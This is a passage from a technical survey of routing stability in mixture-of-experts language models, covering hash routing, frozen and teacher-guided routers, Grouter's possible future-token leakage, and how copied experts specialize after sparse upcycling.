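Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, do without a router. Before training, they fill in a table that gives each token w in the vocabulary to one expert, and the layer computes

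$$y = E_{\text{hash}(w)}(x)$$

The expert still receives the full hidden state x, but its selection depends only on w. The layer also has no gate weight, so only the expert's own computation can change.

"Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models" tested several ways of filling the table that assigns tokens to experts. Each version was trained on Reddit discussions, with 64 experts in a single layer. For comparison, a dense model with about the same computation per token had a perplexity of 24.90, and a Switch Transformer with a learned router had 23.65.

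| How the table picks the expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Current token, with loads balanced | 23.16 |
| Current token, at random | 23.22 |
| Current token, similar tokens kept apart | 23.17 |
| Current token, similar tokens kept together | 23.90 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| Next token, taken from the correct answer | 1.97 |

A random table beats the learned router, but a table that groups similar tokens does worse than the learned router. Roller and colleagues suggest that it helps to send similar tokens to different experts because those tokens are the most important to distinguish. They included the last row, a deliberate cheat, to see how much routing can contribute. That row is also relevant to Grouter.

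Another of their experiments helps to explain the advantage over Switch Transformer. They trained a router whose only input was the token's identity, and it reached 23.43. So about 0.22 of the 0.49 difference between the learned router and the balanced table comes from dropping context. The other 0.27 comes from replacing a learned choice with a fixed one, though that step also removes the gate weight and the balancing loss.

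Fixed routing tables don't always beat learned routing. With 16 experts in each of five layers, a well-tuned Switch Transformer scored 23.00, against 23.21 for hashing (lower is better). On WikiText-103, Switch Transformer was better with a vocabulary of 268,000 words (31.76 against 32.32) and slightly worse with a vocabulary of 8,000 word fragments. Roller and colleagues suspect that learning the routes matters more when there are few experts.

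They also compared hashing with BASE Layer in models of 4.5 billion parameters, and hashing had lower perplexity throughout training. BASE Layer became mildly unstable late in the run. They attribute this to shifting assignments but did not test that explanation.

### A random router that never trains

*Sparse MoE as the New Dropout* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the router random weights and never updates them. The frozen router can still use context because it scores the current hidden state, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. This also means a token's assignment can shift during training as the layers below change its hidden state.

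The cleanest comparison of frozen and learned routing is in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024), which also tests a third version that draws new random router weights at every training step. The models have 295 million parameters and four experts in every layer, two of which are used for each token, and were trained on about 6 billion tokens.

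| Router | Perplexity, Wikipedia in four languages | Perplexity, English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Random, then frozen | 9.81 | 22.69 |
| Random again at every step | 11.75 | 26.88 |
| None (dense, same computation per token) | 10.83 | 24.39 |

The frozen router does about as well as the learned one. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the model, which can learn hidden states that suit the frozen router. Routing that changes completely at every step is worse than having no experts, so these models evidently need somewhat consistent routes, whether or not the routes are learned.

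Each comparison uses a single run. With four experts there are only six possible pairs, so a learned router has little room to do better. The constantly changing router is also a much harsher test than ordinary fluctuation.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues report a larger advantage for frozen routing, but their method, SMoE-Dropout, also steadily raises the number of experts per token during training. On enwik8, a Wikipedia corpus, SMoE-Dropout reached 1.149 bits per character with all its experts active, against 1.190 for a learned router (lower is better). The model with the learned router had trained with a fixed, smaller number of experts, and a model tends to do worse when it uses more experts than it trained with. Also, when every expert is active, the router no longer selects among them. The result is therefore better evidence about increasing the number of experts than about freezing routes.

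Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) later retested SMoE-Dropout on WikiText-103 in *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens*. They again found it nearly tied with a learned router, with a perplexity of 34.67 for SMoE-Dropout and 34.84 for the learned router.

All these comparisons measure quality, so it remains unclear how much steadier the assignments become. In the merged models described earlier, most changes in assignment came from changes in the router's inputs. If the same is true during pretraining, most changes would still occur with the router's weights frozen.

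### Grouter copies routes from a finished model

Random routes are steady but arbitrary. Grouter takes its routes from a model that has already finished training, so they should be both steady and well chosen. Xu and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. *Copying.* A small Transformer encoder reads the raw text and learns to reproduce the scores that the first router in Qwen3-30B-A3B gives to its 128 experts. The encoder has 60 million parameters, 50 million of them in its word embeddings, and trains on 2.6 billion tokens.
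2. *Folding.* If the new model has fewer experts, Xu and colleagues group the source experts that the encoder often selects together and add up the scores in each group. Going from 128 experts to 32 makes groups of four. (For a larger target they add experts, aimed at tokens to which no existing expert gives a high score.)
3. *Rebalancing.* The encoder's last layer trains on 50 million tokens with only a load-balancing loss. Without this step some experts get far too many tokens, although the new model's prediction loss is nearly the same.
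4. *Freezing.* The encoder processes the training text in advance and stores the experts and gate weights for every token. Every MoE layer of the new model then uses the same stored route.

Grouter therefore fixes both the choice of experts and the gate weights, while StableMoE leaves the gate weights free. Grouter needs 24 bytes of storage per token with eight experts. Because the routes are known in advance, engineers can also place texts on the machines that hold the experts they need, which raised training speed by 33.5% on one eight-GPU server and 15.5% on four servers.

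With Grouter, a 550-million-parameter model needed only 23.3% of the training tokens to match the final loss of the best competing method, a learned router with two extra penalties. Xu and colleagues report this headline result as a 4.28-fold gain in data efficiency. They then compared the two methods in four other models.

| Target model | Training tokens | Loss with learned router | Loss with Grouter | Difference |
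|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-GPT-OSS | 30 billion | 3.346 | 2.940 | 0.406 |
| Mini-DS-V2-Lite | 30 billion | 3.057 | 2.469 | 0.588 |
| Mini-Qwen3 | 50 billion | 2.740 | 1.763 | 0.977 |
| Small-Qwen3 | 50 billion | 2.633 | 1.648 | 0.985 |

These differences are much larger than a change to the router normally achieves. For Mini-Qwen3, which has about 3 billion parameters, perplexity falls from 15.5 to 5.8. By comparison, *HERO-MoE* (2026) feeds routing scores from earlier layers into the current router, which lowered the training loss of an 8-billion-parameter model from 1.639 to 1.618.

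Grouter's benchmark gains are smaller than its reduction in loss would suggest. *HERO-MoE* gained an average of 0.85 points over 13 benchmarks from a loss reduction of 0.021. With Grouter, Mini-Qwen3 gained 2.80 points over six benchmarks from a reduction of 0.977. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but a 47 times larger drop in loss came with only about three times the gain in scores.

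### Could Grouter's routes give away the next token?

One possible explanation for such low losses is that the routing leaks information about the tokens being predicted. A language model must predict each token from only the tokens before it. If the router also receives later tokens as input, its choice of experts can depend on the token the model is supposed to predict.

Hash Layers reports that perplexity fell from 24.90 to 1.97 when the true next token picked the expert, which shows how strong such a hint can be. A choice among 64 experts can carry at most 6 bits, and this choice removed about 3.7 bits of uncertainty per token. Grouter's routes can carry much more, because there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 of 128 experts, which amounts to about 40 bits before counting the gate weights. A hint that removed 1.4 bits of uncertainty per token would be enough to explain the whole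 improvement in Mini-Qwen3.

Grouter's encoder appears to see later tokens. Xu and colleagues say it has a "global receptive field" and compare it with a Transformer decoder, which normally hides later tokens. They don't describe a mask that would hide later tokens in the encoder, and they don't report a test for leakage.

The encoder's output doesn't necessarily leak information about later tokens, even though the encoder processes them. It was trained to copy a router in Qwen3-30B-A3B that had access only to the current and earlier tokens. A perfect copy would ignore later tokens, so any leak would have to come from the encoder's copying errors.

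The test of Grouter designs is also evidence against a large leak. After 10 billion tokens, Mini-DS-V2-Lite had a loss of 3.318 with the encoder's routes and 3.342 with a decoder's. Access to later tokens therefore seems to lower the loss by at most 0.024, while this model improved on a learned router by 0.588 after 30 billion tokens. The version without attention can't leak information from later tokens, and its loss was only 0.041 higher than the encoder's.

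This would nearly settle the matter if the two tests were more alike. But Mini-DS-V2-Lite's loss with Grouter was 3.318 after 10 billion tokens in one test and 2.469 after 30 billion in the other, and tripling the data usually lowers loss by much less. The settings may have differed. A model may also need a long time to learn to use a weak signal, which would fit Xu and colleagues' observation that Grouter's lead keeps growing during training. A comparison that stops at 10 billion tokens would then miss most of the effect.

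If the leak came from the encoder's design alone, though, it should help no matter which model's routes are copied. But routes copied from the 550-million-parameter model only matched ordinary training over 20 billion tokens. Either the quality of the source model matters a great deal, as they believe, or that run was also too short.

The evidence doesn't establish a leak, but the 4.28-fold figure shouldn't count as a measure of the benefit of steady routing until someone rules one out. An easy check would be to change the token after position t and see whether the stored route at t changes. A full-length run with the decoder version would be even better. Generating text would also expose a leak, because the later tokens don't exist yet when the model routes each token. The reported benchmarks can't expose one because they score complete passages that already include the answer.

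Xu and colleagues argue that Grouter works because it sends similar tokens to the same expert, whose updates then reinforce one another. This is in some tension with the Hash Layers results, in which Roller and colleagues found that grouping similar tokens made their models worse. The two kinds of similarity differ, since the Hash Layers clusters ignore context, but the conflict is a reason to test Grouter's explanation directly.

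### Guidance from a teacher

Rather than fix the routes, Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*, pull a learning router towards a steadier one. Their models classify images, and the tokens are small patches of a picture. They start with a dense image model that has finished training, freeze it, and attach an extra router to the features in its intermediate layers. This teacher router trains only to spread patches evenly over the experts and to make confident choices. The MoE model, the student, then minimizes

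$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

averaged over its MoE layers. The second term measures how far the student router's probabilities are from the teacher's, and λ sets how much this counts. The student can still depart from the teacher where the task rewards it. In the largest model, the two chose the same top expert for 81% of patches in the first MoE layer and 67% in the last. Once training ends, the teacher is no longer needed.

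Routing settles sooner with guidance. Within the first 50 epochs (passes through the data), more than 70% of guided assignments matched those of the final model. Without guidance, about 40% still differed around the middle of training. Agreement from one epoch to the next stayed near 80% with guidance, but often dropped to 50–60% early in training without it.

Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, rose from 77.85% to 78.78% in the smallest model and from 83.97% to 85.46% in the largest. It isn't clear how much of this comes from steadier routes, because guidance also gives the student extra information from a strong teacher. (The unguided models did learn from a teacher too, but only at their final layer.)

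Kada and colleagues also checked whether the assignments persist through further training. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, the guided model kept 73.75% of its assignments and the unguided one kept 50.56%. They don't make clear whether the teacher was still guiding the router during fine-tuning. If it was, the result shows only that a router stays near its old choices while it is being guided, which is weaker than showing that the assignments last without guidance.

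The accuracy results suggest that the teacher's presence does matter:

| Guidance | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14% | 88.68% | 89.04% |
| Pretraining only | 86.15% | 89.18% | 90.05% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 86.95% | 90.26% | 91.07% |

Without guidance during fine-tuning, the smallest model lost its whole advantage on CIFAR-100 and the largest lost about half. Kada and colleagues infer that the router forgets what it learned from the teacher. That is plausible, but accuracy can fall for other reasons. Agreement figures for the middle row would have been more direct evidence.

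Using the teacher to guide the router throughout pretraining didn't always give the best result. With eight experts, the smallest model reached 77.81% when both the teacher and task losses trained the router throughout, and 78.13% when only the teacher loss trained it in the first half and only the task loss in the second. StableMoE does the reverse, letting the router learn freely first and freezing it later. The 0.3-point difference is small, but it suggests that a router can benefit from learning freely later in pretraining if a teacher has trained it well first.

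### Averaging over similar tokens

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues try to steady the router without a teacher. In their baseline language model, between 10% and 33% of tokens, depending on the layer, changed experts in the last of 60 epochs. They blame the fact that an ordinary router decides for each token separately. Their alternative averages the routing probabilities of all tokens in the passage, with more weight on tokens similar to the current one:

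$$\tilde p_i = \sum_{j} S_{ij}\, p_j, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{x_i \cdot x_m/\tau}}$$

Here p_j is the list of expert probabilities for token j, and the temperature τ sets how much more weight the average gives to the most similar tokens. The layer then picks the experts with the highest values in p̃_i.

Suppose a token has probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two experts, and a similar token has 0.90 and 0.10. If the first token's own probabilities get a weight of 0.7 and the similar token's get 0.3, the first token's averages are 0.627 and 0.373. The gap between the two experts grows from 0.02 to about 0.25, so a small update is much less likely to reverse the choice.

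If two similar tokens are confident about different experts, averaging their probabilities makes both less certain. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical guarantee by averaging only over tokens at least as certain as the current one and by letting τ approach zero. In practice, the method reduced both uncertainty and the share of tokens changing experts. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 34.84 to 32.03.

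A related version takes the weights from the model's attention layer and reached 32.23. It is the safer choice for a language model because the attention layer already hides later tokens. The published formula for the similarity version sums over the whole passage without a mask, so later tokens may leak into the routing, as with Grouter's encoder. A large leak is unlikely here because the two versions' scores are close.

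### Routes from a few steps earlier

The loosest method lets assignments change as much as they like, but slightly late. The DeepSeek-V4 developers call it Anticipatory Routing. At training step t, the current parameters θ_t compute the features, but an older copy of the model, θ_{t−Δt}, picks the experts:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(\theta_{t-\Delta t})} p_i(x;\theta_t)\, E_i(x;\theta_t)$$

(The current gate weights in this formula are an assumption, since only the expert choices are described as old.) The system fetches the text for step t early, runs it through the model as it stands at step t − Δt, and saves the expert choices for step t, so it doesn't need to keep two copies of the model in memory.

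Choosing experts with older parameters is meant to stop loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error that can ruin a long run. The developers found that spikes always came with extreme values in the MoE layers and that routing seemed to make these values worse. One plausible explanation is a loop in which an extreme value changes the next assignments, an expert receives unfamiliar tokens as a result, and its response produces more extreme values. With older parameters, the latest update can't immediately affect which experts are chosen.

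Anticipatory Routing is off most of the time. When the system detects a spike, it goes back to a slightly earlier point in the run, turns the method on for a while, and then returns to normal training. Training takes about 20% longer while the method is on, so using it for 5% of the steps would add about 1% to total training time.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that Anticipatory Routing prevented spikes without hurting performance, but publishes no comparison with and without it. The developers also limited extreme values directly throughout training, so the effects of the two remedies are hard to separate. They say they don't fully understand why either works. Anticipatory Routing probably does little for the long-term stability of assignments, because a token that would have moved to another expert at step 10,000 can still do so shortly afterwards.

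The fixed token-only routes in DeepSeek-V4's first three MoE layers are a form of hash routing. The previous DeepSeek generation had dense layers in those positions, so the change doesn't quite show a preference for hashing over learned routing.

### Steady routes and readable ones

The results in the table come from different models and tests, so each can be compared with the learned router in its row but not with results in other rows.

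| Method | Can the chosen experts change? | Can gate weights change? | Does context affect the choice? | Result against a learned router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash Layers | No | There are none | No | Perplexity 23.16 against 23.65 |
| Frozen random router | Yes, as hidden states change | Yes, as hidden states change | Yes | Perplexity 9.81 against 9.91, and 22.69 against 22.63 |
| Grouter | No | No | Yes, apparently including later text | Loss 1.763 against 2.740, possibly inflated |
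| Teacher guidance | Yes, but less | Yes | Yes | Accuracy 78.78% against 77.85% |
| Similarity averaging | Yes, but less | Yes | Yes, through other tokens' scores too | Perplexity 32.03 against 34.84 |
| Anticipatory Routing | Yes, after a delay | Probably | Yes | No published comparison |

Excluding Grouter's figures, holding routes steady brings modest gains or none. The arbitrary routes of Hash Layers and frozen routers often work about as well as learned ones, which is consistent with StableMoE's small gains from freezing. Teacher guidance and similarity averaging do better, but both give the router new information as well as steadying it.

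The steadiest routing can also be the least useful for interpreting the experts. A hash table that divides 51,200 tokens among 64 experts gives each expert about 800. As with StableMoE's table, each expert's list of tokens is exact and permanent, but a random table groups unrelated words, so the list has no theme to label. Any theme would have to come from what the expert learns to do.

Grouter's routes exist before the new model does, so a researcher could describe which tokens go to expert 12 before training starts. Because all layers share one route, the same description would apply to expert 12 in every layer. It would cover only what the expert receives, but each layer's expert 12 would still learn its own computation. If the encoder does use later text, nobody could obtain the same routes while the model is generating, because that text wouldn't exist yet.

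Routing can still change under teacher guidance, but the teacher provides a fixed reference to compare it with. An auditor could run the same images through the teacher and student at any checkpoint and flag the layers where their agreement had fallen. This requires keeping the teacher after training, even though the student runs without it.

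## What happens to expert roles when a dense model is copied into experts?

Sparse upcycling copies one trained dense block into every expert of a layer, so the experts start out identical, with no distinct roles. Any roles have to form during further training, and with plain copies they often form slowly or weakly. The methods that help mostly work by making the experts or the router less uniform at the start.

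### From one dense block to many experts

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, wanted to reuse the computation already spent on dense models. Their procedure for language models has five steps:

1. Take a trained dense model and choose which feed-forward blocks to replace. They replaced every other one.
2. Copy each chosen block into all the experts of a new MoE layer, 32 in their models.
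3. Copy everything else, including the attention layers, unchanged.
4. Give each MoE layer a new router with small random weights.
5. Continue pretraining with the old settings, from the point where the learning rate had stopped.

The language models were versions of T5, which has an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes the answer. With about 60% extra computation, the smallest upcycled model scored 79.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The dense model scored 77.1 when it was trained for longer with about the same amount of computation.

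If the gate weights of the chosen experts add up to 1, the new model initially gives the same output as the dense one. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) points out that this holds whichever experts the router chooses. Token assignments at this stage would reflect only the router's random weights.

### Why identical experts teach the router nothing

Suppose a layer has two experts, both run on every token, and their gate weights g₁ and g₂ add up to 1. Both experts compute the same function E, so

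$$y = g_1 E(x) + g_2 E(x) = E(x)$$

Right after copying, the experts are identical, so the layer's output doesn't depend on the gate weights as long as they add up to 1. Training normally raises an expert's score when its output is more helpful than the layer's combined output, but here every expert's output equals the combined output, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. If the gate weights don't add up to 1, the router does get a gradient, but it only reflects how large the output should be, so the router still can't learn which copy suits the token.

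The experts can get stuck too. In a toy example, each expert multiplies its input by a single number, every input is 1, and both experts start at 1.0. The ideal output is 1.2 for nouns and 0.8 for verbs, so 1.0 is the best compromise for a dense model. The table shows the experts after one update on a noun and a verb, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Gate weights for the noun | Gate weights for the verb | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
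|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.004 | 0.996 |

In the first two rows, the noun pulls each expert up exactly as much as the verb pulls it down, so the experts don't separate, even though the routing in the second row is uneven. They separate only in the third row, where the random router happens to route nouns and verbs differently. This makes expert 1 slightly better for nouns, so the router begins to favour it for nouns, which makes it better still. Separation can take a while because the differences in routing and between the experts both start out tiny.

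Top-k selection makes the identical copies diverge in the same way, because each expert trains only on the tokens it receives. Komatsuzaki and colleagues relied on this effect. They also tried adding random noise to the copies, but small amounts made little or no difference and large amounts hurt performance.

Meanwhile, any load-balancing loss still pushes the router towards even use of the experts, and early in upcycling the prediction loss offers little resistance.

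*Marco-MoE* (2026), on a family of open multilingual models, attributes the problem to identical experts having no initial differences in their gradients. This is slightly overstated, since a random router gives them different tokens from the first step. But a router can have trouble distinguishing even experts that aren't quite identical. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose builders expanded 20 experts into 460 by making 23 variants of each. They re-initialized half of each variant, yet found that the router had almost no early signal for distinguishing variants of the same expert. They therefore added some randomness to early expert selection to keep all the variants in use until they had time to diverge.

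### When does a model trained from scratch catch up?

If copied experts are slow to take on different roles, a model whose experts start out different should eventually overtake one whose experts start as copies. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with OLMo-1B, a dense model already trained on 2 trillion tokens. They turned it into an MoE model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token, and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from scratch on 610 billion tokens.

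The upcycled model led at first. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens, or 25% of the dense model's training budget, and began to pull ahead at around 600 billion. Komatsuzaki and colleagues had found that catching up took about 120% of their dense model's budget.

These percentages aren't quite equivalent. The 25% counts tokens, but each token passes through two full-sized blocks in the new model and one in the dense model, so the share of computation was higher than 25%. Muennighoff and colleagues also illustrate the 120% figure with a model trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion tokens that matches an upcycled model given 400 billion extra tokens. In the 2022 comparison, both models received the same amount of new training, so the equivalent would be 2.4 trillion tokens each.

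The gap between 25% and 120% is still large, and the set-ups differed in several ways:

- The 2022 language models had an encoder and a decoder, while OLMo-1B has only a decoder.
- In the 2022 encoder, each expert chose the tokens it wanted to process. In the later experiment, the router chose experts for each token.
- OLMo-1B had trained on an unusually large amount of text for its size. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that its parameters suited a dense model so well that upcycling left little room to explore.
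- The upcycled model inherited settings from OLMo-1B that made training less stable. The model trained from scratch used them too, so they don't explain its advantage, but they could have affected when the two curves crossed.

The third explanation has some support. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* reports that the more a dense model has been overtrained, the more slowly the upcycled model's loss falls. The 2022 experiments with image models found that the benefit of upcycling hardly depended on how long the dense model had trained. But they compared upcycling with continued dense training, so they don't show how soon a model trained from scratch would catch up.

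When a model trained from scratch catches up with an upcycled one, that doesn't prove the copied experts failed to specialize. Komatsuzaki and colleagues attribute the faster progress of models trained from scratch partly to their independent experts and partly to a larger learning rate. The 25% figure isn't a general rule either. In *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025), dense models trained on 1 trillion tokens before conversion. After another 500 billion tokens, or 50% of the dense budget, an 8×1.5B model upcycled by plain copying still had a higher average benchmark score than one trained from scratch, 37.4 against 34.5.

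More recent work still treats upcycling mainly as a way to save computation in shorter runs. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that its developers train from scratch because their runs are long and because tokens spent on a dense model could have trained the MoE model directly. It does not conclude that upcycling is ineffective. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) also reports that an upcycled model's advantage shrinks over longer training. Its own method, which splits a dense block into different experts instead of copying it, kept its lead throughout the run. This result fits the idea that starting with identical experts is part of the problem.

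### Domain routing in OLMoE and Mixtral

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared the finished OLMoE-1B-7B with Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. They measured how often tokens from each source, such as scientific papers or code, went to each expert. If routing were even, each expert would receive 12.5% of a source's tokens in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral.

OLMoE departs strongly from this baseline. One expert in its first layer receives nearly all tokens from arXiv scientific papers. The load is much more even for general web text, which mixes many subjects. In Mixtral, each expert receives close to 25% of the tokens from every source in every layer.

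Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts specialize less than OLMoE's because Mistral AI upcycled Mixtral from the dense Mistral 7B, leaving the experts close to their shared starting point. This is a hypothesis, since Mistral AI hasn't disclosed how it trained Mixtral. The two models also differ in other ways, including the number and size of their experts. Mixtral's eight large experts might each have to cover more kinds of text than OLMoE's 64 small ones.

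The models' weights provide better evidence of where Mixtral came from. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used cosine similarity to compare Mixtral's experts with one another and with the feed-forward blocks of Mistral 7B. Cosine similarity is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Mixtral's experts mostly scored 0.2 to 0.4 with one another and about 0.6 with Mistral's block. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, which were both trained from scratch, experts scored close to 0 with one another.

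These numbers are roughly what we would expect if the experts had been copied from the same block. If two experts each had a similarity of 0.6 with the original block and had otherwise changed in unrelated directions, their expected similarity to each other would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The neurons in Mixtral's experts are also largely in the same order, which would be very unlikely if the experts had started from separate random parameters.

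Mixtral probably started from copies of a Mistral block, which shows that copied experts can end up far apart. This doesn't establish that copying caused the weak domain routing.

### How far do copied experts drift apart?

Short training barely changes the copied experts. *DeRS* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined MoE-LLaVA-Phi, a model that answers questions about images. Its builders had copied feed-forward blocks into four experts and fine-tuned the model on about 665,000 examples. Afterwards, the experts' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with one another and with the original block.

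The differences between the experts could also be represented with few parameters. Huang and colleagues trained a version in which all experts in a layer shared one block and each added a small set of its own adjustments. For the Phi model, this reduced the extra parameters from 2.52 billion to 1.11 million. The shared-block version scored 61.1 on average, compared with 60.8 for ordinary upcycling.

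When experts have a similarity above 0.999, most of it comes from the weights they inherited. If training changed each expert by 3% of the length of its original weight vector, and the changes were unrelated, the experts would still have a similarity of about 0.9991. We can therefore infer from the similarity that the changes were small, but not whether they were alike.

Comparing only how the experts changed after copying is more informative. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) makes this comparison for a biomedical expert and a legal expert that started out identical. With plain copying, their updates had a cosine similarity of 36.83% in one model, even though the builders intended them for different fields. When each expert learned only from its own field, the similarity fell below 1% in both model families tested. Copies can therefore diverge if their training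 differs enough, but ordinary routing may not provide that difference.

### Re-initializing half of each expert

Drop-Upcycling makes the experts different before training resumes. Nakamura and colleagues first copy the dense block into every expert as usual. For each expert, they then choose a random half of the neurons and replace their weights with random values with the same mean and spread as the old ones. They replace all of a chosen neuron's weights, so the other neurons still work as they did in the dense model.

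Each expert loses a different random half of the dense model's neurons. When the router picks two experts, about a quarter of the original neurons survive in both, half survive in only one, and a quarter are missing from both. The model starts with less of the dense model's knowledge, but its experts differ in ways the router can learn from.

The next table gives average scores over 12 English and Japanese benchmarks. The MoE models have eight experts per layer, two of which process each token, and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Each column heading gives the size of the dense model used for upcycling, which had already been trained on 1 trillion tokens.

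| Starting point | 152 million | 1.5 billion | 3.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model before conversion | 13.3 | 32.5 | 38.7 |
| MoE trained from scratch | 16.6 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
| Plain upcycling | 17.9 | 37.4 | – |
| Copies with random noise | 18.6 | 39.1 | – |
| Half of each expert re-initialized | 19.7 | 40.3 | 44.4 |
| Experts fully re-initialized | 18.9 | 38.9 | – |

Fully random experts finish ahead of exact copies in both models where the comparison is available. In those runs, whatever the copied blocks contributed was worth less over 500 billion tokens than having different experts from the start. (The attention layers still came from the dense model, which is a large advantage over training everything from scratch.)

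Noise helped here too, unlike in the earlier tests by Komatsuzaki et al. and Muennighoff et al. The type and amount of noise and the length of training may all matter. In shorter runs of 150 billion tokens, re-initializing 10% or 25% of each expert looked promising at first, but 50% gave the best results by the end.

Lou and colleagues later tested the method on other dense models. After 500 billion tokens, it beat plain upcycling by an average of 49.1 to 45.1 with Qwen3-1.7B and 34.7 to 32.8 with Llama3.2-1B. But when they used it with smaller experts, the Qwen model's average on a wider set of benchmarks fell from 50.2% to 23.2%, about the same as training from scratch.

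Small experts don't always cause this failure. *Marco-MoE* combines re-initialization with small experts, made by cutting the dense block into slices and scaling the outputs to match the original. Preserving the dense model's output may be important in that setting. *SPRI* (2026) similarly finds that, when upcycling with little training data, making experts different isn't enough if it also disrupts what the dense model had learned. All the earlier methods it tested in this low-data setting did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. Lou and colleagues' *DivMoE* instead starts with several dense models trained on different domains.

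### What re-initialization did to routing

Nakamura and colleagues compared how the 1.5-billion-parameter versions routed English, Japanese and code. The model trained from scratch and the one whose experts were half re-initialized both sent these kinds of text to noticeably different experts. The plainly upcycled model did not, and its routing depended on how they applied the load-balancing loss.

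With global balancing, which computes one loss over all layers together, the plainly upcycled model relied on two experts and left most of the others underused or unused. A global loss can fail to penalize this kind of collapse. If the first layer uses only experts 1 and 2, the second only experts 3 and 4, and so on, the combined totals look even although each layer leaves six of its eight experts unused.

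With layer-wise balancing, where each layer has its own loss, the same model used its experts almost evenly for every kind of text, except in the last layer. This resembles Mixtral's routing and makes the hypothesis about Mixtral more plausible. The model trained from scratch had the same number of experts and did develop domain preferences, so the number of experts alone can't explain even routing. However, the layer-wise model was trained on only 40 billion tokens, and more distinct routing could have developed later.

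### Starting with a better router

Ran, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Router Upcycling*, leave the copied experts alone and replace the random router. Before training, they run text through the dense model and extract information from its attention layers, which already compare tokens with one another. They use this to initialize eight small routers per layer and a vector, called a key, for each of the eight experts. Each router projects the hidden state into a shorter vector, compares it with every expert's key, and contributes to the expert's score:

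$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{(W^j x)\cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d'}} = \frac{\big(\sum_{j=1}^{8} W^j x\big)\cdot K_i}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

Here W^j is router j's projection matrix, K_i is expert i's key, and d′ is the key's length, which is 128 in the main experiment. The layer selects the two experts with the highest scores.

Adding the eight routers' scores gives the same result as adding their projections first and using one linear router, as the right-hand side shows. The eight routers therefore can't express any choice that an ordinary linear router couldn't, although Ran and colleagues argue that an ordinary one is too simple for upcycling. The benefit of using eight must come from better starting weights or from the way the extra parameters change training.

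The results fit this explanation. After 100 billion tokens, the method averaged 45.83 on ten benchmarks, compared with 43.78 for plain upcycling. A two-layer neural network router is more flexible than a linear one, but it scored only 41.98.

The method also made routing much less even in the last layer. With eight experts, an even split would give each an average weight of 0.125. In plain upcycling, the experts' average weights for code ranged from 0.109 to 0.135. With the new router, expert 4 had a weight of 0.282 for mathematics but 0.039 for Wikipedia, while expert 6 had 0.050 for mathematics.

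### Does uneven routing mean different functions?

These routing weights describe only what the router does, so they make expert 4 look like a mathematics expert without showing that its computation is specialised. The router's initial parameters come from a trained attention layer, so it may already have treated mathematics and Wikipedia differently before the first update, when all eight experts were identical. Someone labelling the experts by their routing weights at that point could have found apparent specialists even though every expert performed the same computation.

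Ran and colleagues also compared the experts' outputs. In the layers they highlight, the average cosine similarity between those outputs was 2.3% to 4.0% lower than in plain upcycling. This is evidence of some functional divergence, but it is much smaller than the difference in routing. Small differences in output could still matter for particular tokens, and an average would not show this.

In the balancing experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, two models made by plain upcycling had similar losses and benchmark scores over 40 billion tokens, although one mostly used two experts and the other used all eight almost evenly. If the eight experts had already developed useful differences, neglecting most of them should have hurt performance. The copies therefore seem to have been largely interchangeable at that stage in both models.

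Experts with different weights can still compute similar functions, partly because the same neurons in a different order compute the same thing. Lo and colleagues found that Grok-1's experts gave similar outputs for the tokens they tested, even though the experts' weights had almost no similarity. Reordering the neurons to match raised the similarity substantially, but only to around 0.01, so the experts seem to have learned similar behaviour in different ways.

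A more direct test would run the tokens routed to a supposed mathematics expert through another expert, keeping the gate weights fixed, and measure the change in prediction loss. If the loss on mathematics hardly rose, the label would describe the expert's inputs more than its abilities. Repeating the swap at several checkpoints would show when copied experts stop being interchangeable, which we can't learn from routing percentages alone.

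## Do experts built for named roles keep them after further training?

Unlike copied experts, which start without roles, experts have roles from the start when builders train a separate model for each subject or choose which expert receives each kind of text. Experts can lose these roles whenever training continues. They have kept their abilities best when later training didn't change their parameters. After 500 billion tokens of joint training, one merged model had kept less than half of what its mathematics and code specialists had gained. Most of the evidence is benchmark scores for whole models, which don't show what each expert does.

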